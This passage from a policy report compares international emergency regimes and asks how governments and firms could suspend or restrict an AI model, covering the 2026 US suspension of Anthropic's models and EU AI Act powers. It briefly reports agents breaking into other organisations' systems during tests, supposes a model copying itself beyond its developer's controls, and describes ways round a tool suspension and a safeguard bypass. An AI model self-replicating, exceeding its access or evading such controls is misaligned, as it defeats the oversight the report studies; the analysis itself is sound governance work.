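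Governments had planned to finish the annex for the World Health Assembly of May 2026, but on 1 May they agreed that they needed more time, as WHO (2026) announced. Ada Derana's *Ebola and hantavirus outbreaks sign of our dangerous times* (2026) attributed the deadlock to disagreement between wealthy and developing countries. After another round in November, negotiators reported "significant progress" on access and benefits. They planned three more rounds before a new deadline in May 2027, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026).

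Airlines do not need virus samples, so WHO could not use this model for flights. It would have to offer airlines money instead, as Ferrell and Agarwal suggested with their auction.

### Contracts for the seabed

The International Seabed Authority controls access to the minerals of the deep seabed outside any country's jurisdiction. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a private company may explore or mine there only if it has a contract with the Authority and a state party sponsors it. The company therefore has duties to an international body under its contract and to its sponsoring state under national law.

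The sponsoring state must take reasonable steps to make the company comply. In a 2011 advisory opinion, the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea said that the state must have suitable laws and enforce them diligently, but is not automatically liable for the company's actions. The judges held developing and developed countries to the same general standard, partly to keep companies from seeking sponsors with lax rules.

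The Authority can also give a company orders in an emergency. Its contractors must promptly report incidents that threaten serious harm to the marine environment. While the Authority's Council considers what to do, the Secretary-General can impose temporary measures for up to 90 days. The Council can then order the company to suspend or change its operations. If the company seriously and persistently breaks the rules, the Authority can fine it or end its contract. WHO has no comparable power over an airline or a ship.

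The Council is not known to have issued such an emergency order. By 2025, companies had explored under the Authority's contracts but had not begun commercial mining, so there had been few occasions to issue one.

Subsidiaries of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, held exploration contracts with the International Seabed Authority under the sponsorship of Nauru and Tonga, but governments had not agreed on rules for commercial mining. In April 2025 the company applied instead to the United States for permission to mine the international seabed. The United States is not a party to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea and has its own 1980 law for issuing such permits. In July the Authority's Council ordered an inquiry into whether the Authority's contractors were meeting their obligations.

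The Authority could threaten to end the subsidiaries' contracts, but that threat matters less to a company that expects to get the same minerals through another government. The company might still struggle to establish ownership, since states that respect the convention could refuse to recognise its title to what it mines. The Authority's influence therefore depends on how many states refuse to bypass it.

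### Sanctions lists that banks apply

The UN Security Council reaches banks through national law. Its sanctions resolutions bind all UN members, which must freeze the assets of the people and organisations that its committees list. Each government then writes this duty into its own law. Banks check their customers against the list, usually with software, because they risk fines or prosecution under that law if they handle a listed person's money.

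UN sanctions can reach private firms within days. On 17 October 2001 the UN committee for sanctions against al-Qaida and the Taliban added Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, to its list. Two days later the European Commission added him to the European Union's list, which directly bound every bank in the EU. His assets there were frozen before he had seen any evidence against him.

Reversing the decision to freeze Kadi's money took far longer. In 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the EU measure against him because he had no chance to defend himself, but the Commission listed him again. The Security Council created an ombudsperson in 2009 to review requests for removal, and its committee took him off the list in October 2012. The committee could freeze his money without any bank's agreement, and for eleven years banks could not safely release it without official permission.

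Some UN sanctions listings have taken longer than others to reach banks. The international standard is to freeze assets without delay, ideally within hours. Some countries give UN listings immediate legal effect, while others must first pass a measure of their own, which can take days or weeks. The process is quick where governments already have the law in place and only need to add a name.

Banks often go further than the list requires, much as some airlines go further than WHO advises. They have refused payments for aid work in countries such as Somalia and Syria, because they earned small fees on them and a mistake could bring a heavy fine. In December 2022 the Security Council exempted humanitarian payments from its asset freezes, but banks can still refuse to make them.

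### Financial standards and the listing of states

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Its recommendations, like WHO's temporary recommendations, are not legally binding, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to them, and their governments turn them into rules for banks and other firms. FATF has a much better way of following up on its recommendations than WHO does.

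Experts from other countries examine each country's laws and how well its authorities apply them, and FATF publishes the results. A country with serious weaknesses normally has a year to improve before FATF decides whether to put it on its "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring. FATF puts the worst cases on a "black list" and can call on its members to take countermeasures against them.

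FATF put Pakistan on the grey list in June 2018 with a plan of 27 tasks. Pakistan passed several new laws and prosecuted more people for financing terrorism, but it missed its deadlines, and in 2021 FATF added seven tasks. FATF removed Pakistan from the list in October 2022.

Private firms provide much of the pressure. Foreign banks check customers from a listed country more closely or stop serving them, which makes trade and borrowing more expensive. In a 2021 IMF working paper, Kida and Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduced a country's capital inflows by 7.6 percent of GDP on average, though the statistics may not fully separate this effect from other economic problems that listed countries often have. Still, the threat of listing puts pressure on finance ministers that health ministers do not face when they ignore WHO's travel advice.

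FATF checks in advance whether a country has the laws and officials to act on a decision such as a UN sanctions listing, and it also examines what banks do. Its peer reviews take many months and a country can stay on its list for years, so FATF could not steer a response to an outbreak. WHO's Regulations include no similar review of whether a government could influence its airlines in an emergency.

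### Nuclear operators that inspect one another

Companies and other operators of nuclear power stations founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster. All the world's commercial operators belong to it. The founders had a strong common interest, since an accident at one plant can turn the public and governments against every other plant. Unlike airlines competing for passengers on the same route, nuclear operators also mostly sell electricity in separate markets, so one operator loses little by helping another.

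The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) sends teams of specialists from other operators to a plant for a couple of weeks. They watch the staff at work, compare what they see with good practice elsewhere and report weaknesses to the management. The reports are confidential, which encourages staff to speak openly but keeps the public from learning which plants did badly. WANO cannot fine an operator or close a reactor, but it can appeal to the chief executive and rely on the embarrassment that a poor review causes among colleagues.

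The Fukushima accident of March 2011 exposed gaps in this system. WANO existed to prevent such disasters, but its reviews had concentrated on the daily operation of plants and paid little attention to how an operator would cope with a severe accident. The operators that belong to WANO responded in October 2011 by agreeing to cover emergency preparedness and some aspects of plant design, and to review each plant every four years instead of about every six.

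Mutual inspection has had more effect when a regulator backed it. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an American operators' association that WANO drew on, criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the US regulator shut the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty in the control room. INPO then sent the owner's directors a damning assessment of its management, and the company's president resigned in 1988. Joseph Rees, who describes the case in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), argues that INPO depended on having the regulator's power behind it. Insurers can provide a milder incentive. The American nuclear insurer NEIL, for example, has used INPO's ratings when setting premiums.

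WANO's effect on safety is hard to measure, because regulators, better equipment and experience have also made plants safer. It has at least got operators to share information about faults they might have preferred to hide, even though some of them compete with each other and some are in countries hostile to each other.

### The four routes compared

The table groups the seabed contracts with WHO's contracts and lists both UN sanctions and FATF under national law. "Speed" means the time an international body needs to influence a firm after deciding to act, or the usual length of the process if there is no emergency decision.

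| Route | Who can require the firm to act | Speed | Sanction | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion: Task Force, ICAO, IATA and UN appeals | Nobody | Days to weeks | None, apart from criticism | No airline known to have resumed a route because of it; may have encouraged willing airlines |
| Contract: WHO and influenza manufacturers | WHO, under the contract | Years to negotiate; supply should begin with production | Binding arbitration; other terms vary | About 11 percent of future pandemic vaccine production promised; untested in a pandemic |
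| Contract: WHO and manufacturers under the Pandemic Agreement | WHO, once contracts exist | Not yet in operation | Not yet settled | Annex unfinished; new deadline May 2027 |
| Contract: International Seabed Authority | The Authority and the sponsoring state | Immediate temporary measures possible | Fines, suspension or loss of the contract | No emergency order known; one contractor's parent applied to the United States instead |
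| National law: UN sanctions lists | The firm's own government | Hours to weeks | Fines or prosecution under national law | Banks freeze assets widely, but also refuse lawful payments |
| National law: FATF standards | The firm's own government | Months to review a country; years on the list | Public listing of the state; national penalties for firms | Many countries have changed their laws, including Pakistan |
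| Mutual inspection: WANO | Nobody, unless a regulator steps in | Reviews about every four years | Pressure from other operators | All commercial operators take part; major gaps found after Fukushima |

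## Which firms would an AI emergency regime have to reach?

An international body could try any of these routes in an AI emergency, but it would first need to know which firms could stop the harm and how quickly. No AI emergency regime modelled on the IHR exists. Suppose one did, and it declared an emergency because someone was using an AI model to break into hospital networks. Six kinds of firm would have some control over what happened next: the designer of the chips, their manufacturer, the cloud provider that owns the computers, the developer that trained the model, the host that runs it for customers, and the businesses that use it. One company may fill several of these roles.

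Hardware is easier to control than data or algorithms, as Sastry, Heim and colleagues argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but chips are physical objects that authorities can find, count and withhold, and very few companies make the most advanced ones.

### Who makes the chips and who runs the models

Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon in the United States and Huawei in China design the chips that provide the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity. *AI Chip Sales*, a dataset from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, covers all five companies.

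These companies rely on other firms' factories, above all those of Taiwan's TSMC. TSMC had a record 72.5 percent of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). The figure covers all kinds of chips, so it is only a rough guide to AI chips. Counterpoint Research put South Korea's Samsung at 7 percent and China's SMIC at 5.3 percent in late 2025. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) reported that advanced production lines were short of capacity, so a designer that lost its place at TSMC could not easily go elsewhere.

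Taiwan is not a member of the UN or WHO. If an AI regime had a similar membership and sent its recommendations only to member states, the government with authority over TSMC might not receive them.

Three American companies, Amazon (26 percent), Microsoft (19 percent) and Google (16 percent), together had 61 percent of the cloud market in the third quarter of 2026, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Only about a third of that market was specifically for AI. Epoch AI estimates that these three and two other American companies, Meta and Oracle, owned 71 percent of the computing capacity of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

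The smaller providers matter because a customer that loses its account with one provider can look for another. ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* listed Oracle and China's Alibaba at 4 percent each. ITPro's *Cloud infrastructure spending just hit an eight-year high* reported that nine specialist AI providers were among the 40 largest cloud companies. Some of the specialists are European, such as Nebius in the Netherlands and Nscale in Britain.

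Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five leading developers used at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. OpenAI used about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceX's AI business, formerly xAI, 0.6 million. All five are American or American-owned, although DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

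Together these five developers used roughly 6 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world total in operation at about 16 million, or 12 million if new chips take longer to install, so the five used between 38 and 51 percent of it. Much of the rest probably ran smaller developers' models and other software, such as the systems that choose what people see on social media. A request addressed only to the five leading developers would not have covered any of that computing.

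A host sells access to models that run on its computers, including models that other companies trained. In late 2025, Amazon's service offered Anthropic's Claude and 18 models whose parameters anyone can download, while Google's service offered versions of Kimi and DeepSeek, both from Chinese developers (Computer Weekly, *Global cloud infrastructure spending hits $102.6bn in Q3 2025*). If an international body had asked the Chinese government to restrict DeepSeek's model, the copies on Google's computers could have kept running until Google or the US government acted.

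Business users are by far the largest group and are spread across the world. OpenAI's products alone have around a billion users, including private individuals. Many companies also build a model into software they sell to other firms, whose employees may not know which model they are using.

### What each firm could do in hours, days and months

The table shows what each kind of firm could do if it were willing and prepared. The law may limit or require some of these actions.

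| Kind of firm | Within hours | Within days | Within months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer or manufacturer | Stop new shipments | Identify recent buyers | Slow the growth of computing capacity; build controls into new chips |
| Cloud provider | Suspend accounts; preserve logs | Help investigators trace activity to a customer | Improve identity checks and the detection of risky work |
| Developer | Restrict access; disable tools; revoke credentials; pause training | Add filters; move essential customers to a substitute | Retrain and test the model before restoring it |
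| Model host | Withdraw a model or feature from its own service | Move customers to other models | Agree emergency terms with developers |
| Business user | Disconnect the model from its own systems | Switch to another model or to manual work | Build and test a fallback |

Developers have the widest choice of responses. In *Deployment Corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) listed what a developer can do when a model turns out to be dangerous after release. It can block particular users, limit how often people use the model, remove a feature, ban a type of use or shut the model down. It can also combine these measures, for example by keeping full access for emergency services while restricting everyone else.

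A firm can shut down an AI system quickly. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay 16 hours after its release in 2016, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica three days after its release in 2022. But neither had been available long enough for many businesses to depend on it.

The speed of a response also depends on who is allowed to decide. In one hypothetical example from O'Brien and colleagues, a model starts to misbehave while the chief executive is asleep. The security team cannot find the cause, so it consults its emergency plan and shuts the model down without waiting for permission. A company without such a plan might lose hours looking for someone willing to cut off its customers.

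Pausing training stops work on a future model. This helps if the training itself is dangerous, for instance because the model can access external computers while it trains. It does not affect the models that customers already use.

A cloud provider can suspend a customer's account within hours. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, judged this highly feasible because providers control the hardware and the software that gives customers access to it, and they already cut off accounts. Providers also keep billing records that show who rented the machines and how much computing they used. A provider would need to preserve these records before it routinely deleted them.

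However, a provider usually cannot tell which model a customer is running. Heim and colleagues thought that providers could probably distinguish the training of a large model from the large-scale use of a finished one. But to cut off a particular model, a provider would have to look at the customer's code or data, or else suspend the whole account. Further technical work might change this. A customer could also divide the work among several providers, so that each saw only part of it.

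Stopping chipmakers' shipments would have very little effect at first, because every computer already installed would continue to work. The world's AI computing capacity roughly tripled in 2025, growing almost 10 percent a month. At that rate, stopping all shipments for 72 hours would leave capacity about 1 percent lower than it would otherwise have been, and stopping them for three months would leave it about a quarter lower. The effect would also be delayed, because delivered chips can take weeks or months to go into operation, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains.

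A halt in shipments is also hard to target. TSMC could refuse to make chips for Nvidia, but Nvidia's chips go to thousands of customers, nearly all of whom would have nothing to do with the emergency.

Most of these actions are technically simple, yet firms do not seem well prepared to take them together. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls current incident response "fragmented and sometimes improvised" and recommends standard plans for each role in the supply chain. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) gives the main tasks to the same firms, with developers restricting their models and cloud providers suspending access to hardware. It also recommends regular exercises so that staff remember the procedures.

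### What would keep running

A developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model, because anyone can download its parameters and run a copy. O'Brien and colleagues accepted that their measures were "largely unenforceable" for such models. The same problem arises if someone steals a private model.

Cloud providers could still stop some copies of an open-weight model. Serving a large model to many people takes a lot of chips, and most large-scale services run on cloud providers' computers. A provider could remove the model from its own hosting service at once, but it would have more trouble finding a customer who had rented computing capacity and installed the model privately.

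Copies outside data centres would be even harder to stop. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutting down an AI system that runs only in data centres as fairly straightforward. It is unclear whether anyone could shut down a system that had spread widely to personal computers. The paper suggests further research into approaches such as switching off parts of the electricity grid, which might do more harm than many of the incidents it was meant to stop.

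According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), open-weight models have trailed the best private ones by about four months since January 2026 on an index of general capability. If a private model showed a dangerous ability in January, an open-weight model might therefore have a similar one by May, though a particular ability could arrive sooner or later than that. Restricting the private model would give other firms a few months to repair vulnerable software but would not solve the problem permanently.

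Some developers also own their data centres, so no outside provider could cut them off. Google designs its own chips, owns around a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity, and trains and hosts its own models. If it refused a request, no other firm in the chain could quickly act in its place. Heim and colleagues wanted the rules for cloud providers to cover such companies too, so that they could not avoid the rules by classing their computing as internal.

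OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and the companies they rent it from can be competitors. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent an entire data centre, Colossus 1, from xAI. If an international body asked xAI to suspend Anthropic's account, xAI might gain customers by complying too eagerly. Anthropic would want to be sure the request was genuine and no broader than necessary.

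Firms have good reason to hesitate before shutting down a model that customers depend on. O'Brien and colleagues warned that a shutdown could lead to deaths in some industries, as well as financial losses. They recommended that developers use their contracts to reserve the right to restrict a model, and that customers keep a fallback, such as an older model or human staff. But an older model may be unable to do the same work, and a customer may never have tested the switch.

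The developer also loses money, and its competitors may gain the customers it cuts off. O'Brien and colleagues suggested that AI companies could share some of these losses through a mutual insurer like the protection and indemnity clubs that cover shipowners. Such a club would need strict payment rules, or more careful developers could end up paying for a careless competitor's mistakes.

### A request to suspend one model's tools for 72 hours

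A request as simple as "suspend model X's use of external tools for 72 hours" might require many firms to cooperate. A language model on its own only produces text. It can act on other computers because the software around it gives it tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a program that runs code. The model writes an instruction to use a tool, and the software carries it out and returns the result. O'Brien and colleagues' list includes limiting tool use, which is milder than a shutdown because the model can still answer questions.

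If model X belonged to an American developer that keeps its parameters private, the developer would need to know which versions of the model the requested suspension covered, when the 72 hours began, what counted as a tool and whether any customers were exempt. It could then turn off the tools on its own servers, such as web search, and reject any customer's request that offered the model other tools. It would also need to know whether the suspension applied to its own staff, who may use the model with tools that customers never see.

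Customers could get round the suspension by having their own programs ask model X to write an instruction as ordinary text, which the programs would then carry out. This might look to the developer like normal help with programming. The developer could filter such answers or suspend customers who seemed to be evading the restriction, but would probably block some harmless work too.

The request would also have to reach companies that host other firms' models, because some may be too large to leave out. Microsoft, for example, sells access to OpenAI's models on computers that OpenAI does not control. Epoch AI estimates that these computers may add about 25 percent to the capacity OpenAI uses. Only about half of OpenAI's own capacity served users in 2025, so by a rough calculation, Microsoft may have supplied around a third of the capacity that served OpenAI's models.

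Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that a developer may be unable to redirect computing capacity to its own research when another company uses that capacity to host the developer's model. Whether the developer could still turn off a feature of the hosted model depends on how the service is set up and what the companies' contract allows. O'Brien and colleagues recommended that developers require any partner holding a model's parameters to follow their emergency decisions. Without such a term, the host might want a separate emergency request containing the same details the developer received.

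If the developer complied, a cloud provider that only rented out the computers would have little to do except preserve records. It could not switch off one model's tools. If the developer refused, the provider could suspend the developer's account, but this would also stop models that nobody had complained about. A developer with several providers could keep operating through the others. Chipmakers could do nothing useful within 72 hours.

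Business users would need to know which functions were about to stop and when they would return. Otherwise, a shop that used model X for refunds might find that the model had paid a customer but not recorded the payment. Some businesses would switch to another model. The research firm Omdia said in 2025 that customers increasingly saw support for several models as a requirement, Computer Weekly reported. Switching would be harmless if only model X was dangerous, but it would defeat the purpose of stopping model X if the other model had the same fault.

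Some activity would continue even if every firm complied. If model X had already installed a program on someone else's computer, the program could keep running without the model. If the model had copied itself elsewhere, the developer's controls would not affect the copies. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) argues that containing such a system means removing its ability to spread and operate freely, both globally and locally, by cutting off what it depends on. Suspending tools at one company would not remove that ability.

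The request would be much weaker if model X were open-weight. The developer and each host could disable tools only on their own services. People with downloaded copies could choose whether to comply, and nobody has a complete list of them.

Timing would also be difficult. WHO issued its recommendations of May 2026 five days after its declaration, and a request for 72 hours would have to come much faster to be useful. Someone would also have to decide what happened when the request expired, because the developer might otherwise restore the tools before anyone had found the fault. O'Brien and colleagues' list includes keeping a withdrawn model off the market until an independent review approves its return, but that could take far longer than three days. In one of their examples, the restrictions last several months.

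### How far the comparison with airlines holds

In both the airline and AI industries, a few firms make most of the important decisions and can make them quickly. An AI developer could disable a model's tools at least as fast as US airlines suspended their flights to China in 2020.

Airlines are also a precedent for using one firm to control what others do. Heim and colleagues pointed out that governments already make airlines check passengers' identities, keep records and refuse boarding, and they proposed similar tasks for cloud providers. The US do-not-board order of July 2026 worked similarly. An airline can check a name against a list, but a cloud provider may not be able to see which model is on its computers.

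The leading AI firms are based in fewer countries than the airlines were. The airlines that had to decide whether to keep flying to West Africa during the 2014 Ebola outbreak came from at least eight countries, whereas most of the leading AI developers and cloud providers are American. The US government could therefore reach most of these AI firms, but a regime without the United States would have little effect on them. It is far from certain that the United States would join, since it is not a member of WHO or a party to the Convention on the Law of the Sea.

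The comparison with airlines fails mainly because WHO usually wanted them to keep flying, while an AI emergency body would often ask firms to stop. The AI body's task would be easier in this respect, because a developer can disable a feature on its own service without anyone else's help, while an airline needs others' cooperation to keep a route open.

WHO was dealing with airlines that were too cautious, whereas an AI body might face developers that were not cautious enough. An airline that stopped flying to Freetown avoided putting its crew at risk and flying a half-empty aircraft. A developer that suspended a popular feature would give its customers a reason to try a competitor. The cruise lines of 2020 are a closer parallel, since each could have gained customers by resuming cruises before the others.

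An AI body would sometimes want firms to keep providing a service. It might ask a developer to keep a model available to hospitals, or to the people defending a network against an attack, while restricting it for everyone else. The developer might prefer to shut the model down completely, because that would be simpler and reduce the risk of a lawsuit. The body would then have WHO's problem of persuading a company to provide a service it would rather stop.

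## What can governments order AI firms to do in an emergency?

A developer that ignores an international body may still obey its own government. Suppose again that the body asks for a 72-hour suspension of model X's external tools. To enforce this request, a government needs a law that covers the right firm, lets officials act within a day or so, and carries a penalty large enough to deter the firm from refusing. Many laws let officials demand information from AI firms, but fewer let them restrict a model. Laws on chips mostly control where chips may go rather than who may run those already installed.

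In June 2026 the US government did something close to what the test request asks for.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Department of Commerce about two models it had released days earlier. Mythos 5 was its most powerful model, and Fable 5 was a version for the general public with extra safeguards. From then on, Anthropic needed a licence before it could let any foreign national, including its own employees, use either model anywhere in the world. By midnight the company had disabled both models for everyone, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*.

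The Commerce Department therefore caused the suspension, although its order covered only foreigners. Anthropic cut off Americans too because, as Rozenshtein (2026) explained in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, it could not reliably tell its users' nationalities. It also withdrew the models from other companies' platforms, including Amazon's.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* identifies two legal grounds, a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on interim controls for emerging technologies and a section of the export regulations on military intelligence.

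The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement applies at once, whereas a regulation usually goes through public comment first. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress that such letters do not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications. A company that exports without a required licence risks a civil fine of roughly $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction, and a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison.

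The government said it had tried asking first. According to David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, a partner that both sides trusted had shown how to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Rozenshtein notes that the partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents it computers. An unnamed official accused Anthropic of "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

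Anthropic disputed the danger, saying in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique it had reviewed found only a few minor, previously known software flaws that other public models could also find. Kessler said the government had relied on its own assessment of the risk. Neither side explained what technical changes had settled the matter, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026), so an outsider can hardly judge who was right.

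On 26 June, Commerce eased the restrictions on Mythos 5. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* reported that listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees no longer needed a licence. On 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic planned to restore Fable 5 the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the company had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and cooperate on protocols for future models. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the restrictions.

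A similar letter could require a licence for foreigners to use model X's tools, and the developer could comply within hours. But the June letter had a global effect only because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. A developer that checked nationality could keep the tools on for Americans, including its own American staff, so the letter would help little if the model itself was dangerous.

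### Is using a model an export?

American export law covers "technology" as well as goods. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country. A model's parameters fit the definition of technology well, but a customer who types a question receives only an answer, not the parameters.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that sending a model's answer counts as a release. In a 2016 rule, the export-control bureau said that potential access to technology alone is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The government could reply that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it many questions and training its own model on the answers. However, the rule on releases to foreigners inside the country exempts object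 code, the form of a program that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the original program from it. It is hard to see why laborious copying should matter for a model but not for ordinary software.

The House of Representatives seems to have shared the doubt about remote use. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' use of controlled technology over the internet. The bill would be unnecessary if existing law clearly covered such use.

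Rozenshtein considered a narrower argument, that some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology if they contained information necessary to develop, for example, software for cyberattacks. That would justify blocking those answers, but Commerce had restricted the whole model. To justify restricting the whole model, Commerce would have to show that the developer's filters were too weak to block those answers reliably.

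The legal grounds were also odd. The section on military intelligence concerns particular users and countries, including China and Russia, yet Commerce applied the order to nearly all foreigners. A customer sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the export law did not cover use of the model. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which made the case much less urgent.

According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Commerce had often sent "is informed" letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but the breadth of the Anthropic order was unprecedented. Some observers suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. The government reportedly had no plan to restrict comparable models from other developers in the same way.

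The threat of another letter may now be enough to make a developer comply. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme in which developers can show powerful models to the government up to 30 days before release. When a congressman asked what would happen if a developer stayed out, Kessler answered that companies knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal". Ghaffary and Eastland reported in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that OpenAI had already limited its new model GPT-5.6 to approved partners at the government's request. An American developer would probably respond quickly if Washington asked it to suspend model X's tools.

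### Other American powers

The R Street Institute argued that export controls work only where there are physical bottlenecks, such as shipments that officials can trace by serial number. This is a good objection for models that people can download. The events of 12 June showed that it is weaker for a private model, which runs on servers the developer controls or rents.

For chips, the letters work largely as designed. Commerce used them in August 2022 to restrict Nvidia's and AMD's sales of advanced processors to China, and in April 2025 to restrict sales of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion. In November 2024 Commerce reportedly ordered Taiwan's TSMC to stop supplying certain advanced chips to Chinese customers, which it could do because American rules also cover many foreign chips made with American technology. Commerce can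 use these orders to keep chips from particular buyers, but not to shut down a data centre in the United States.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block or regulate transactions after declaring a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The president could use it against a foreign group that was renting American computers to run model X. It would be much harder to use against an American developer serving American customers, because the Act covers property and transactions in which foreigners have an interest. It also exempts "informational materials", and a developer could argue that a model's answers qualify. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed using these powers to make cloud providers identify foreign customers and report some of their large training runs, but there is no sign that the rule became final.

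The Defense Production Act may be more useful for keeping a service running. The president can make firms prioritise orders he considers necessary for national defence, which under the Act includes protecting critical infrastructure. For instance, he might make a cloud provider reserve capacity for people defending hospital networks. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act to make Anthropic supply its models without certain limits on military use.

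An order to stop is harder to base on the same law. Commerce's regulations allow directives that make a firm stop producing an item or using a facility, but their purpose is to distribute scarce resources for national defence. A court might not accept that turning off a model's tools distributes anything. The criminal penalty for a wilful violation is up to $10,000 or a year in prison, which is small for a large company. Congress also has to keep renewing most of the Act.

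The Act also lets the president demand information. President Biden used it in an October 2023 executive order to make developers report on the training and testing of their most powerful models. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

### State laws and the White House accord

California's law on frontier models has applied since January 2026. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires safety incidents to be reported within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois lawmakers have added independent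 audits to such duties.

None of these states can use its reporting law to order the developer to turn off model X's tools. A 72-hour reporting deadline would also be too late to inform a decision on whether to suspend the tools for the first 72 hours. Audits could help earlier by checking whether a developer can restrict a model at short notice.

In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required AI developers to be able to fully shut down their models, but the governor vetoed it.

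On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, though Trump called it morally binding, and it gives the government no new power to suspend a model. Because the signatories include a chip designer as well as developers, officials could use the accord as a list of contacts in an emergency.

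### The European Union's powers over models

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, gives the European Commission direct powers over companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever the companies are based. The Commission has been able to use these powers, through its AI Office, since 2 August 2026.

Under Article 91 the Commission can request documents and other information. If these are insufficient, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model through the developer's interface or even the source code. The Commission can also evaluate a model to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU, for instance after a warning from the scientific panel that advises it. Article 93 lets the Commission tell the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

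The Act calls these measures "requests", but a company that ignores them can be fined under Article 101. The maximum fine is 3 percent of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €30 billion could owe up to €900 million, far more than it could under the Defense Production Act or the state laws.

So far the Commission has mostly requested information. The first formal requests went out on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The earlier date is probably more reliable, because Mätzler's firm represents developers before the AI Office. One set of requests concerned safety and security, and another went to more than 30 companies that had not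 published detailed summaries of their training data.

In October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had supplied documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed that the office had sent requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, but did not name the companies.

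Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official offered a compromise in which the rules would not apply to a test itself, but would apply once a model had escaped the test and affected the EU market. This is sensible policy, though the text of the exemption makes no such distinction. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) also reports that legal experts question how far the Commission's powers extend. The dispute would matter if an international body asked a developer to pause training, but not for model X if customers in the EU were already using it.

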